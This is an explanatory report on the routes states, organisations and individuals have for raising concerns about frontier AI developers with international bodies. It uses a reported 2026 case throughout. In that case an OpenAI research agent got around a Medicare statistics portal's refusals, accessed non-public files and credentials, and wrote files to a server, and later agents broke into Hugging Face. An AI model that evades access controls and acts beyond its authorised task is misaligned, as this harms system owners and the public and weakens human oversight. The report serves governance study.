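# How states and third parties can raise concerns about frontier AI developers with international bodies

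## What does it mean to refer a concern about an AI developer to an international body?

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few countries host one, but people almost everywhere use their models or depend on computer systems that those models can reach. Someone outside a developer and its home country who has a concern about its conduct may want to make a referral, which formally puts the concern before a body with authority to consider it. Governments, unions and private citizens have long made referrals to international bodies, which are institutions set up jointly by several states, on matters such as weapons, working conditions and pollution. As of early December 2026, no international body has a referral procedure made for frontier AI. An incident in Australia that year illustrates what this means in practice.

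### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, researchers at the US company OpenAI were using an internal model as an agent, a program that browses websites and takes actions on its own. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that its task was to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia website that publishes figures from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site had refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals, opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, as Anthony Albanese told reporters in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Reuters, in The Straits Times'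 *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, described the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only in August, when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its security team had a record of the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach by Albanese's dates, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security flaws. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated its impact "low". The prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September.

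Albanese made the matter public on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had already complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the intrusion, the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but The National reported that he would not say in advance what they might be. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, told reporters the impact was "relatively minor". The two positions are compatible, because the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient records, so the direct harm was small, and much of the government's anger was about how long it had gone without knowing.

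OpenAI's account differs from the government's mainly in emphasis. The company said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), it attributed the gap between August and September to the need to establish what had happened and what information the model had reached. In its 28 September statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and its handling of it, and called the episode a new kind of cyber incident that poses a global challenge. It also tightened network restrictions and monitoring and promised an Australian task force with independent experts.

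Australia responded to the incident through domestic channels. Albanese announced a rapid review by government agencies, sent the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for advice on whether to involve the federal police. None of these steps referred it to an international body, although Altman had briefed the UN Security Council on AI in the same city that day.

The domestic steps did not lead to a case against the company either. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets'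 reports, says the federal police told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If that is right, the prime minister's public anger did not lead to a formal report to police, even in Australia.

### Five questions

Procedures for referral differ a great deal from one field to another, and five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who may make the referral?
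2. About whom may they make it?
3. On what grounds?
4. Must the body respond?
5. What can the response lead to?

Referring a concern first requires standing, the legal entitlement to make a referral. Some procedures admit only states. Others admit third parties more widely, meaning anyone other than the developer and its host state, such as another government, an organisation, a researcher, an employee or a member of the public. Standing can also be permanent or occasional. A state with a permanent right of referral can file without seeking political permission each time, while a state without one may have to persuade a majority of a council to put its complaint on the agenda.

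The second and third questions define the subject matter. They overlap with admissibility, the conditions a referral must meet before the body considers its substance. For example, a procedure may require the complainant to name a specific rule, attach evidence, or try the national courts first.

The answer to the fourth question is a matter of degree. A secretariat may only have to acknowledge the complaint, or it may have to register it and pass it to the accused for comment. A panel may have to reach a decision with reasons by a deadline. Possible outcomes range from a published opinion, to a request for information or an inspection, to a binding order. A right to file achieves little if the body can ignore the complaint, or if it must respond but can only send a letter.

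The Australian case also contains several acts that resemble a referral. One is an incident report, in which a developer gives notice of its own conduct, as OpenAI did in its email to Services Australia on 10 September. Unless a law dictates otherwise, the developer decides when to send such a report and what to put in it. In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Reuters had noted in September that OpenAI disclosed some earlier incidents late and chose not to disclose others. OpenAI's account of the Australian incident also changed. Its email reported no evidence that the model had reached credentials (passwords, keys and the like). Less than three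 weeks later, according to Anews' summary, its fuller statement listed credentials among the things the model had accessed.

A referral lets someone other than the developer start the process and, ideally, check the facts. Incident reports are still needed, since Australia had nothing to refer until OpenAI's email arrived. Albanese said that investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach*. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, mentions Australian work towards common global standards for reporting safety incidents. Such standards would give outsiders more information to act on, but would not by themselves give them a body to take it to.

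In a lawsuit, the claimant asks a court to rule on the claimant's own legal rights. The claimant must find a court with power over the defendant, show that the defendant broke a law and usually show a loss. Someone who makes a referral may have suffered no loss, and in many procedures leaves the investigation to the international body. A state's application to an international court, however, is both a lawsuit and a referral.

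Public letters and speeches are easier to tell apart from referrals, because they oblige nobody to do anything. In the week of the disclosure, Albanese joined other leaders in a statement that called for better AI safeguards and warned that containment efforts were falling behind the technology. The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026) reported that he also urged countries, in an address to the General Assembly, to put aside their differences and deal with problems like AI together. The statement and the speech may have influenced opinion, but neither required an official to open a case, question OpenAI or reply to Australia.

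### Why companies are hard to reach

Even if Australia had found a body willing to listen, it would have had difficulty with the second question, which is whom the concern is about. Treaties are agreements between states, and they generally bind the states that have joined them, not companies. Most international bodies get their authority from a treaty or from the consent of their member states, so they can examine only what a state did or failed to do. For a frontier AI developer, the relevant state is normally the host state, where the developer works and whose law applies to it.

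A company's misconduct does not automatically count as its host state's misconduct. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's acts become the state's own only in narrow circumstances, chiefly where the state directed or controlled them or later adopted them as its own. OpenAI attributed the Medicare intrusion to a model that did something the company had not intended, which is a long way from state direction. (The distinction matters much less where the developer is itself an organ of the state, because then the developer's conduct is the state's conduct.)

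The remaining basis for a complaint is the host state's own duty. Under international law, states are expected to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm to other states, and a treaty may add more specific obligations. Australia would therefore have had to complain that the United States failed in a duty to prevent OpenAI's agent from entering the Australian portal, or to warn Australia. It would have needed to show that this duty exists and covers the conduct of AI agents, that the harm was serious enough to trigger it, and that US authorities knew or should have known of the risk and did too little.

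Each step is hard to establish on these facts. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact minor. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until August, so the US government can hardly have known in June. Australia might reply that the duty concerns the general risk and that the United States had no adequate rules to control it. The National noted in September that Congress had passed none of several bills to regulate AI companies. But the lack of a statute breaches international law only if the state was obliged to legislate or to achieve the same result by other means.

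Making the complaint about the US government instead of OpenAI also has practical drawbacks. The conduct that Albanese complained about most, the late email to a public mailbox, becomes background evidence. Any recommendation or order goes to Washington, and OpenAI has to hand over its logs only if US law requires it. A dispute with a company also becomes a dispute with an ally, which a government may not want over a statistics portal. Albanese met President Donald Trump in New York the day before announcing the breach and declined to say whether he had raised it, according to *AI po raz pierwszy włamało się do rządowego systemu*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

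The most important exception is the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission investigate and fine the providers of AI models directly. A few international procedures also accept complaints about companies but cannot compel the companies to take part.

### Three kinds of concern

A referral may be based on an incident, a breach of a rule or promise, or a danger that has not yet caused harm.

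The Medicare intrusion is an incident with a date, a place, an identifiable victim and traces on a server, and complaint procedures generally suit such facts. A complaint would be weaker on access to evidence, because OpenAI held most of it, and on seriousness, because many bodies apply a threshold. An intrusion into a public statistics site might fall below that threshold, even though the same behaviour at a hospital or a power grid would not.

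A developer can breach an obligation without causing damage, but there must be a text to compare its conduct with. In June 2026 Australia had no rule that required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. The government now plans a bill for 2027 that would let the new regulator penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models. A developer's own promises can also serve as the text if they are precise enough. On 18 September a ministerial staff member told Services Australia that, according to news reports, OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within twelve if they needed minor investigation. The staff member could not tell whether the Medicare breach fell into either class. A body that received a complaint about a broken promise would have started with the same uncertainty.

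Much of the debate about frontier AI is about harms that have not yet happened, and existing procedures handle these worst. Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare incident as minor but said they might be more serious in other areas, so his worry was largely about future agents. Suppose that on 17 June, the day before the incident, an outside researcher or an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn an international body that the company was running an internal model on the open internet without the safeguards of its public products. No one had yet been harmed, and Australia had no better claim to standing than any other country with websites. The warning would have cited no broken rule, and the evidence would have been in company records that OpenAI had not yet checked for signs of trouble. Specialists could also have disagreed in good faith about how likely an intrusion was.

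An international body may also act on such a warning too late. A procedure that requires national remedies first, then written comments from the host state, then a hearing can take years, while a developer may finish and release a model in months. A faster body has to act on weaker evidence and will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

Reporting near misses partly avoids the problem, because they can be documented and give some evidence of future risk. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian review recommended exploring ways to support prompt reports of near misses, including legal protection for developers and others who disclose them. Arms control treaties go further and let states act on suspicion alone, but they specify in advance which materials or weapons inspectors should look for. States have not agreed on a comparable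 description of a dangerous AI model, so a body that received a warning about one would first have to decide what would count as confirming it.

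## Can a state take the matter to the United Nations or an international court?

Any of the United Nations' 193 member states can raise a concern about a frontier AI developer with the organisation's political bodies, even if the developer has not harmed that state. Getting those bodies to act is much harder, because the United States, where OpenAI and several of its main rivals are based, has a veto in the Security Council. Another state also cannot bring the United States before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, without US consent.

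### How a concern reaches the Security Council

Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, any member state may bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction, to the attention of the Security Council or the General Assembly. Every UN member has a vote in the Assembly. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. A "situation" may arise from what a company did, so Article 35 avoids the difficulty that most international procedures have with private developers. The right is permanent, and it is the closest thing states already have to a standing right of referral for frontier AI.

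To use this right, a state writes to the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, circulates the letter to all fifteen members. The Council's provisional rules of procedure require the president to call a meeting when a state brings a matter under Article 35. In practice, though, the president consults the members first, and the Council may take no further action if no member supports the letter.

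When the Council meets, it first adopts its agenda, usually without a vote. If a member objects, the members vote on whether to take up the matter. Under Article 27 of the Charter, this procedural decision needs nine votes, and permanent members cannot veto it. The rule goes back to the 1945 San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter, where smaller states feared that the great powers would use the veto to silence complaints. The great powers replied in a joint statement that no single member could stop the Council from considering and discussing a matter brought to it.

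In September 2006, for example, the Council voted ten to four to put Myanmar on its agenda, although China and Russia voted against. Four months later the same two states vetoed a draft resolution on Myanmar. Even without a veto, a proposal can fall short of the nine votes it needs. In March 2018 a proposal to hear the UN's human rights chief on Syria failed with eight votes.

Australia did not have a seat on the Security Council in 2026, but it could have sent a letter about the Medicare portal incident and asked to speak as a state whose interests were affected. France held the presidency in September, followed by Greece and Latvia. A sympathetic member could also have raised the incident under one of the Council's broad existing agenda items. Australia could probably have obtained a public discussion, but the Council could have ended it without taking any decision.

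### Where the veto returns

The veto applies once the Council moves from discussing a matter to acting on it. Article 34 of the Charter lets the Council investigate whether a dispute or situation is likely to endanger international peace and security if it continues. An investigation would have helped Australia, since OpenAI held most of the evidence. Under the 1945 joint statement, permanent members could veto an investigation because it might start a chain of events that could end in enforcement. The Council has not always followed this. In 1959 it appointed a subcommittee to inquire into events in Laos after its president ruled, over Soviet protests, that the decision was procedural.

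Before imposing binding measures such as sanctions, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that how this test applies to AI has yet to be worked out. It also finds that the Council lacks structured technical advice and has trouble attributing responsibility where private companies and opaque algorithms are involved. The paper is mostly about AI in armed conflict, but attributing responsibility would be at least as hard when an AI agent did something its developer had not intended. An incident involving a statistics portal with no patient records would also be a weak basis for finding a threat to the peace.

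Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling it peacefully, but this may not stop the United States from vetoing action in a case about an American developer. The rule does not extend to binding measures, and it covers only a "dispute", so a permanent member can keep its vote by calling the matter a "situation". Council members have seldom applied the rule since the UN's early years. Lawyers often cite 1960 as the last clear case, when Argentina applied it after complaining that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

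The Corfu Channel dispute went through nearly every stage of the procedure. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took the matter to the Security Council, which appointed a subcommittee to examine the evidence. The Soviet Union then vetoed a draft resolution stating that the minefield could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge. Britain did not vote because it was a party to the dispute. In April 1947 the Council recommended that the two states take the dispute to the ICJ. The Soviet Union abstained, which allowed the recommendation to pass.

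Australia would have had more difficulty than Britain in showing that it had a dispute with another state. It had complained publicly about OpenAI, so the United States could have answered that it was not a party to the dispute and was free to vote. It would probably then have vetoed a request for an investigation. But since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of any veto to debate it, so the United States would have had to defend its veto in public or stay silent while others criticised it.

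### The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council discussed frontier AI on the day that Albanese disclosed the Medicare intrusion. France had convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI makes it easier to access cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On that reasoning, the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The meeting's agenda item was the very general "Maintenance of International Peace and Security", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

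Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

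Four guests opened the meeting: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. People who represent no state speak to the Council under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, which lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. The invitation procedure is brief. In the United Nations (2025) transcript of an AI debate a year earlier, the president proposes the invitations, hears no objection and declares the matter decided. Guests have no say in what the Council does next. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* noted that the company heads took no part in the Council's decisions.

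Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", The Indian Express reported. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted independent evaluations, legal liability for developers and mandatory authorisation for the most advanced systems, FrenchWeb reported.

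Altman's requests were mostly about shared information. He called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He added that the standards should not entrench established companies.

Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models, notification of incidents that matter for global security, and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. He offered to host outside evaluators at Anthropic and give them access like a food inspector's, though FrenchWeb pointed out that it was unclear who would appoint them and who could enforce their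 conclusions.

All three called for better reporting of incidents, which might have made Australia's wait for OpenAI's email much shorter. But none of the proposals these outlets reported would have given states a right to bring a complaint.

The meeting was a debate on a theme, with no complainant or respondent. Delangue described how OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems in July, and the head of OpenAI addressed the same meeting, but nobody asked the Council to establish what had happened. Delangue instead asked for a general duty on companies to share full records of what their agents do.

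The session ended without an international agreement, according to the headline of a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Still, several members wanted public authorities to know more. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments needed "the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing". Latvia proposed an informal group of experts, which could at least give the Council the technical advice it lacks. Greece supported examining AI's consequences for peace but did not want the Council to replace the bodies that write technical rules.

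Any new complaint procedure at the Security Council would face opposition from permanent members. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 尚 and 谭 (2026) write that the United States rejected new global governance structures and that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls nationally.

### The Secretary-General and the General Assembly

Australia could also have approached the Secretary-General. Article 99 of the Charter allows the Secretary-General to alert the Council to any matter that in their opinion may threaten international peace and security. António Guterres seemed receptive, as he had named runaway AI among three "existential threats" days before the Assembly opened. But the power is discretionary, and no state can require him to use it or explain why he has not. Using it would also return the matter to the Council, where a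 permanent member could veto a resolution. Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed the draft resolution that followed.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly. The Assembly can debate a matter and make recommendations, although under Article 12 of the Charter it should not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling. It can also set up a body to collect and preserve evidence, as it did in 2016 for serious crimes in Syria when the Council was deadlocked. A similar body for AI incidents could receive material from Australia and other victims, but it could not make OpenAI hand over its logs. Interest in AI has grown at the Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the 2026 general debate, up from five delegations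 four years earlier. But states that mention AI in a speech may not vote for an inquiry into an American company.

Article 96 of the Charter also allows the Assembly and the Security Council to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. UN agencies can do so if the Assembly has authorised them and the question falls within their work. In 1996 the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question on the legality of nuclear weapons because it lay outside the agency's remit, but it answered the Assembly on the same subject. A state cannot request an opinion by itself and has to assemble a majority, as the Pacific island state of Vanuatu did when it led the campaign for an opinion on climate change. The Assembly adopted that request by consensus in March 2023, and the court replied in July 2025.

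Australia could campaign in the same way for an advisory opinion on what states must do to prevent harm from AI developed on their territory. The opinion would apply to every host state and carry legal weight, although it would not be binding. The court would not establish what the agent had done, and if it took as long as it did over the climate opinion, it would answer more than two years after the request.

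### The host state's duty to prevent harm

The answer to such a question would depend largely on the host state's duty of reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence. Courts and tribunals have developed this duty mainly in disputes about pollution.

The first of the leading cases concerned a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal had already awarded compensation, and it now set rules for how the smelter must operate. A state worried about a developer's future AI agents might want a similar order. However, Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide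 what it owed, so it did not dispute that it was responsible for a company's fumes.

In its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court never established who had laid the mines that struck British warships in Albanian waters. It inferred from Albania's close watch on the coast that Albania must have known of them, and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. The judges allowed such inferences because a victim often cannot get evidence from another state's territory. Australia would have the same difficulty with OpenAI's records, but there is no comparable sign that US officials were watching the run in June. A state that suffered a similar intrusion today would have a better argument, because the Hugging Face break-in in July gave every government notice of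 the general risk.

The *Pulp Mills* case, which Argentina brought against Uruguay, is closest to Australia's complaint about late notice. Uruguay had authorised two mills on a shared river without first informing the joint commission the two countries had set up by treaty. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill that had opened kept running. The court also said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance, including against private operators. But Uruguay's duty to notify came from the river treaty, and Australia has no such treaty with the United States for AI incidents.

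The climate opinion went further on private companies. The judges held unanimously that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. They added that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The level of care depends on the scientific evidence, the seriousness of the risk and the state's own means. The United States would owe a high level of care because of its wealth and technical expertise. Its lawyers could point to measures that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, listed to the Security Council. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that these include work with developers on testing new models and clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of security flaws.

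It is uncertain whether any of this extends to AI agents. Apart from Corfu Channel, these cases are about the physical environment. In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at the UN on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts through information technology. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a binding duty of due diligence specific to cyberspace. A court might still apply the general duty to a serious AI incident, but the Medicare intrusion would be a poor test case because it caused little direct harm.

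### Why consent blocks most court cases

Australia could not sue OpenAI at the ICJ, because only states can be parties there. A state has to answer a claim only if it has consented. It can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute or by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court, which is how Argentina sued Uruguay. It may also declare generally that it accepts the court's jurisdiction in disputes with other states that have done the same. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although a state chooses whether to accept it and can withdraw.

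About 75 states have made such a declaration, including Australia. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for rebels there. China's government rejected its predecessor's declaration in 1972 and has not made a new one. Neither of the two countries that host most frontier AI developers therefore has a declaration in force. Declarations apply only between states that have both made one, so Australia cannot use its own to bring a case against either country.

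The remaining option is a treaty. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires its parties to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to computers. The convention allows parties to take a dispute to the ICJ, among other options, but only if both sides agree.

Australia could still file a claim and invite the United States to accept jurisdiction for that case alone. The court would send the application to the United States and take no further step unless the United States agreed. France accepted two invitations of this kind in the 2000s, from the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti. The United States tried this method in the 1950s against the Soviet Union and its allies over incidents involving American aircraft, and they refused.

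Even if both states consented, the court could hear the claim only if a dispute existed between them when it was filed. In 2016 the court dismissed the Marshall Islands' claims against Britain, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament because it found no such dispute at the time of filing. Australia would therefore have to raise its legal objection with the US government first, whereas Albanese took his publicly known complaint to Altman. A judgment might also be hard to enforce. The UN Charter lets the winning state ask the Security Council to act, but when Nicaragua did so after winning its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed the resolution.

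### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty on AI could supply the consent and the specific obligations that general international law lacks. The most developed so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. Australia took part in the negotiations, and the United States signed on the first day, but signing without ratifying does not bind it to carry out the convention's duties. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not done so by the end of 2025.

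The convention would require parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies for people whose rights those systems violate. It would apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other private developers, each party would have to address the risks but could choose how. Parties would also have to report regularly to a Conference of the Parties.

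If two parties disagree about the convention, they must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the Conference may help. The convention does not allow either party to take the other to court or demand an investigation. Even if the convention bound both Australia and the United States, a complaint about the Medicare intrusion might fall outside its scope. States need not apply it to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agent ran on an internal model, and an intrusion into a statistics portal would hardly meet that exception.

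## What can organisations and individuals do at the United Nations and the OECD?

Only states can use Article 35 of the UN Charter or sue at the International Court of Justice. A patients' group, an AI researcher or a member of the public can instead write to the UN's human rights experts, and can also complain about a company to a government office that applies guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Both routes can reach a private developer directly, but neither can force it to take part. Outsiders can also send material to the UN's scientific panel on AI, but the panel has no duty to consider it.

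### Letters from the UN's human rights experts

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 states, appoints independent experts, known as special procedures, to follow particular subjects or countries. At the end of 2024 there were 60 mandates and 87 serving experts, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). Their subjects include privacy, freedom of expression, and business and human rights.

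Anyone can send the experts information through an online form. The victim need not go to court first, and the state concerned need not have ratified a particular treaty. The sender should explain what happened, when and where, and who the alleged victims and perpetrators are. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre advises senders to say whether the victims agree, since a letter to the authorities may name them. The experts keep the sender's identity confidential but do not consider anonymous submissions, according to *Submit a complaint*, a guide from IDSN, a network that campaigns against caste discrimination.

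If the experts take up a case, they write to the government and sometimes to a company. They send letters of allegation about past violations and urgent appeals about current or potential ones, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty's *Submission of information to the special procedures*. In 2024, for example, holders of at least eight mandates wrote jointly to a Chinese hydropower company, Huadian Jinsha River Upstream Hydropower Development.

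The recipient usually has 60 days to reply, or 48 hours if the letter concerns a draft law or the expert plans a press release. The UN then publishes the letter in an online database, along with any reply, so the questions become public even if a company ignores them.

The experts can also ignore a submission. ISHR (2026), an organisation that helps people use the UN human rights system, warns that the experts' teams have limited capacity and that not all submissions lead to action. Senders may struggle to find out what happened to theirs. A UN cash shortage has made these problems worse, according to CIVICUS's *Independent Special Procedures under attack amid reprisals, sanctions, and de-funding*.

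Letters to companies and other non-state bodies have become more common. The experts wrote to 76 such recipients in 2020, according to the UN Human Rights Council, and to 145 in 2024. The share of all letters that received a substantive reply hardly changed, at about 48% in 2020 and 47% in 2024. More detailed figures for three months, from the UN Human Rights Council's *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2025), show large differences between recipients:

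| Recipient | Letters sent, December 2024 to February 2025 | Letters with a substantive reply by 30 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 1 |
| Businesses and other non-state recipients | 26 | 7 |

These numbers are small, and a substantive reply may deny everything. The American figure probably reflects policy, because the United States stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in February 2025. In July 2025 it also imposed sanctions on the expert for the Palestinian territories, partly because, it said, she had sent accusatory letters to American companies, including technology companies.

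The experts have written to large technology companies before. In 2018 the expert on human rights and counter-terrorism wrote to Facebook, now Meta, that its definition of terrorism was too broad. That letter concerned what users could post, so a letter about the safety of a frontier model would need a different basis. The experts on business and human rights provided part of that basis in a 2025 report on how governments and companies buy and use AI. They said companies must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, even when the system comes from someone else, according to the UN's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.

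The Medicare portal incident would make a weak submission. The obvious right to invoke is privacy, but the portal held no patient records, so it would be hard to name a victim. A warning before the incident would have had the same problem, because even though an urgent appeal can cover a potential violation, the experts would have wanted to know whose rights were at risk and how. A breach of a hospital's patient files would suit the procedure much better.

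### The human rights chief's letter to AI developers

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, runs the office that supports these experts but does not choose their cases. He has approached AI developers himself. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that a few men had almost unlimited power over AI, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he called for international limits on the technology and independent verification, and said his office would deal directly with the companies.

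A week later he wrote to states and frontier AI developers. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that he warned of "unprecedented risks" and urged them to work on rules for advanced models through international forums.

Türk's letter was a general appeal. In a letter of allegation, the special procedures describe particular events, ask the recipient to explain them and set a deadline for the answer. An organisation that wanted answers about one incident would therefore do better to approach the special procedures than Türk, even though he has the higher office. His interest might still help, since his staff handle the submissions.

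### Why treaty complaints run only against states

Eight UN committees accept complaints from individuals who say that a state has violated their rights under a human rights treaty. Unlike the special procedures, the committees must consider any complaint that meets their conditions, and they give reasons for their decisions. But they can examine only the conduct of states. A committee can hear a complaint only if the state has accepted the procedure and the victim has tried the national courts first, unless those courts offer no effective remedy.

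A person harmed by a company must therefore argue that a state failed to protect them. This can work even when the harm has many causes. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, found that Australia had done too little to protect Torres Strait Islanders from the effects of climate change. Australia has accepted several of these procedures, so an Australian whose medical records were exposed by an AI agent could eventually complain about Australia's safeguards.

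The same person could not complain about the United States or China, neither of which has accepted individual complaints under any of the eight treaties. A complaint against another state that hosts a developer might be possible. Sixteen children brought a case against five countries, and in 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child agreed that a state can be responsible for harm that emissions from its territory cause to children abroad. It rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

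### How the OECD's National Contact Points handle complaints

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on responsible conduct in areas such as human rights, disclosure and consumer protection. About 50 governments have adopted them, including those of the United States and Australia but not China. Each of these governments must run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints about companies. The Guidelines are not legally binding on companies, but a complainant can challenge a company's conduct without having to show that a state did anything wrong.

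A union, a campaign group or an individual with an interest in the matter can file a complaint. It normally goes to the NCP of the country where the problem arose or, if that country has none, to the NCP of the company's home country. A complaint about the Medicare intrusion could start in Australia, although the Australian and American NCPs would have to agree on which of them should lead, because OpenAI ran the agent from the United States. A Chinese developer that operates in Australia could also face a complaint there, even though China has no NCP.

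The NCP first makes an initial assessment, which should take about three months. It checks that the complaint is made in good faith, that there is some evidence for it, and that the issue relates to the Guidelines and to the company's activities. If a court is already dealing with the matter, the NCP also considers whether its own work would help. Accepting a complaint does not mean the company has done anything wrong.

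The NCP then offers mediation, which either side may refuse. The NCP publishes a report if the parties agree on a solution, or a final statement, usually with recommendations, if they do not. It must also publish its reasons if it rejects the complaint at the start. The procedure should take a little over a year, but some cases take much longer.

The British and Australian NCPs can state whether a company failed to follow the Guidelines, but the American NCP, part of the State Department, has traditionally not done so. No NCP can fine a company or order it to hand over documents. A government can impose consequences of its own. In 2015, Canada withdrew diplomatic support abroad from a mining company that had refused to take part in the NCP process.

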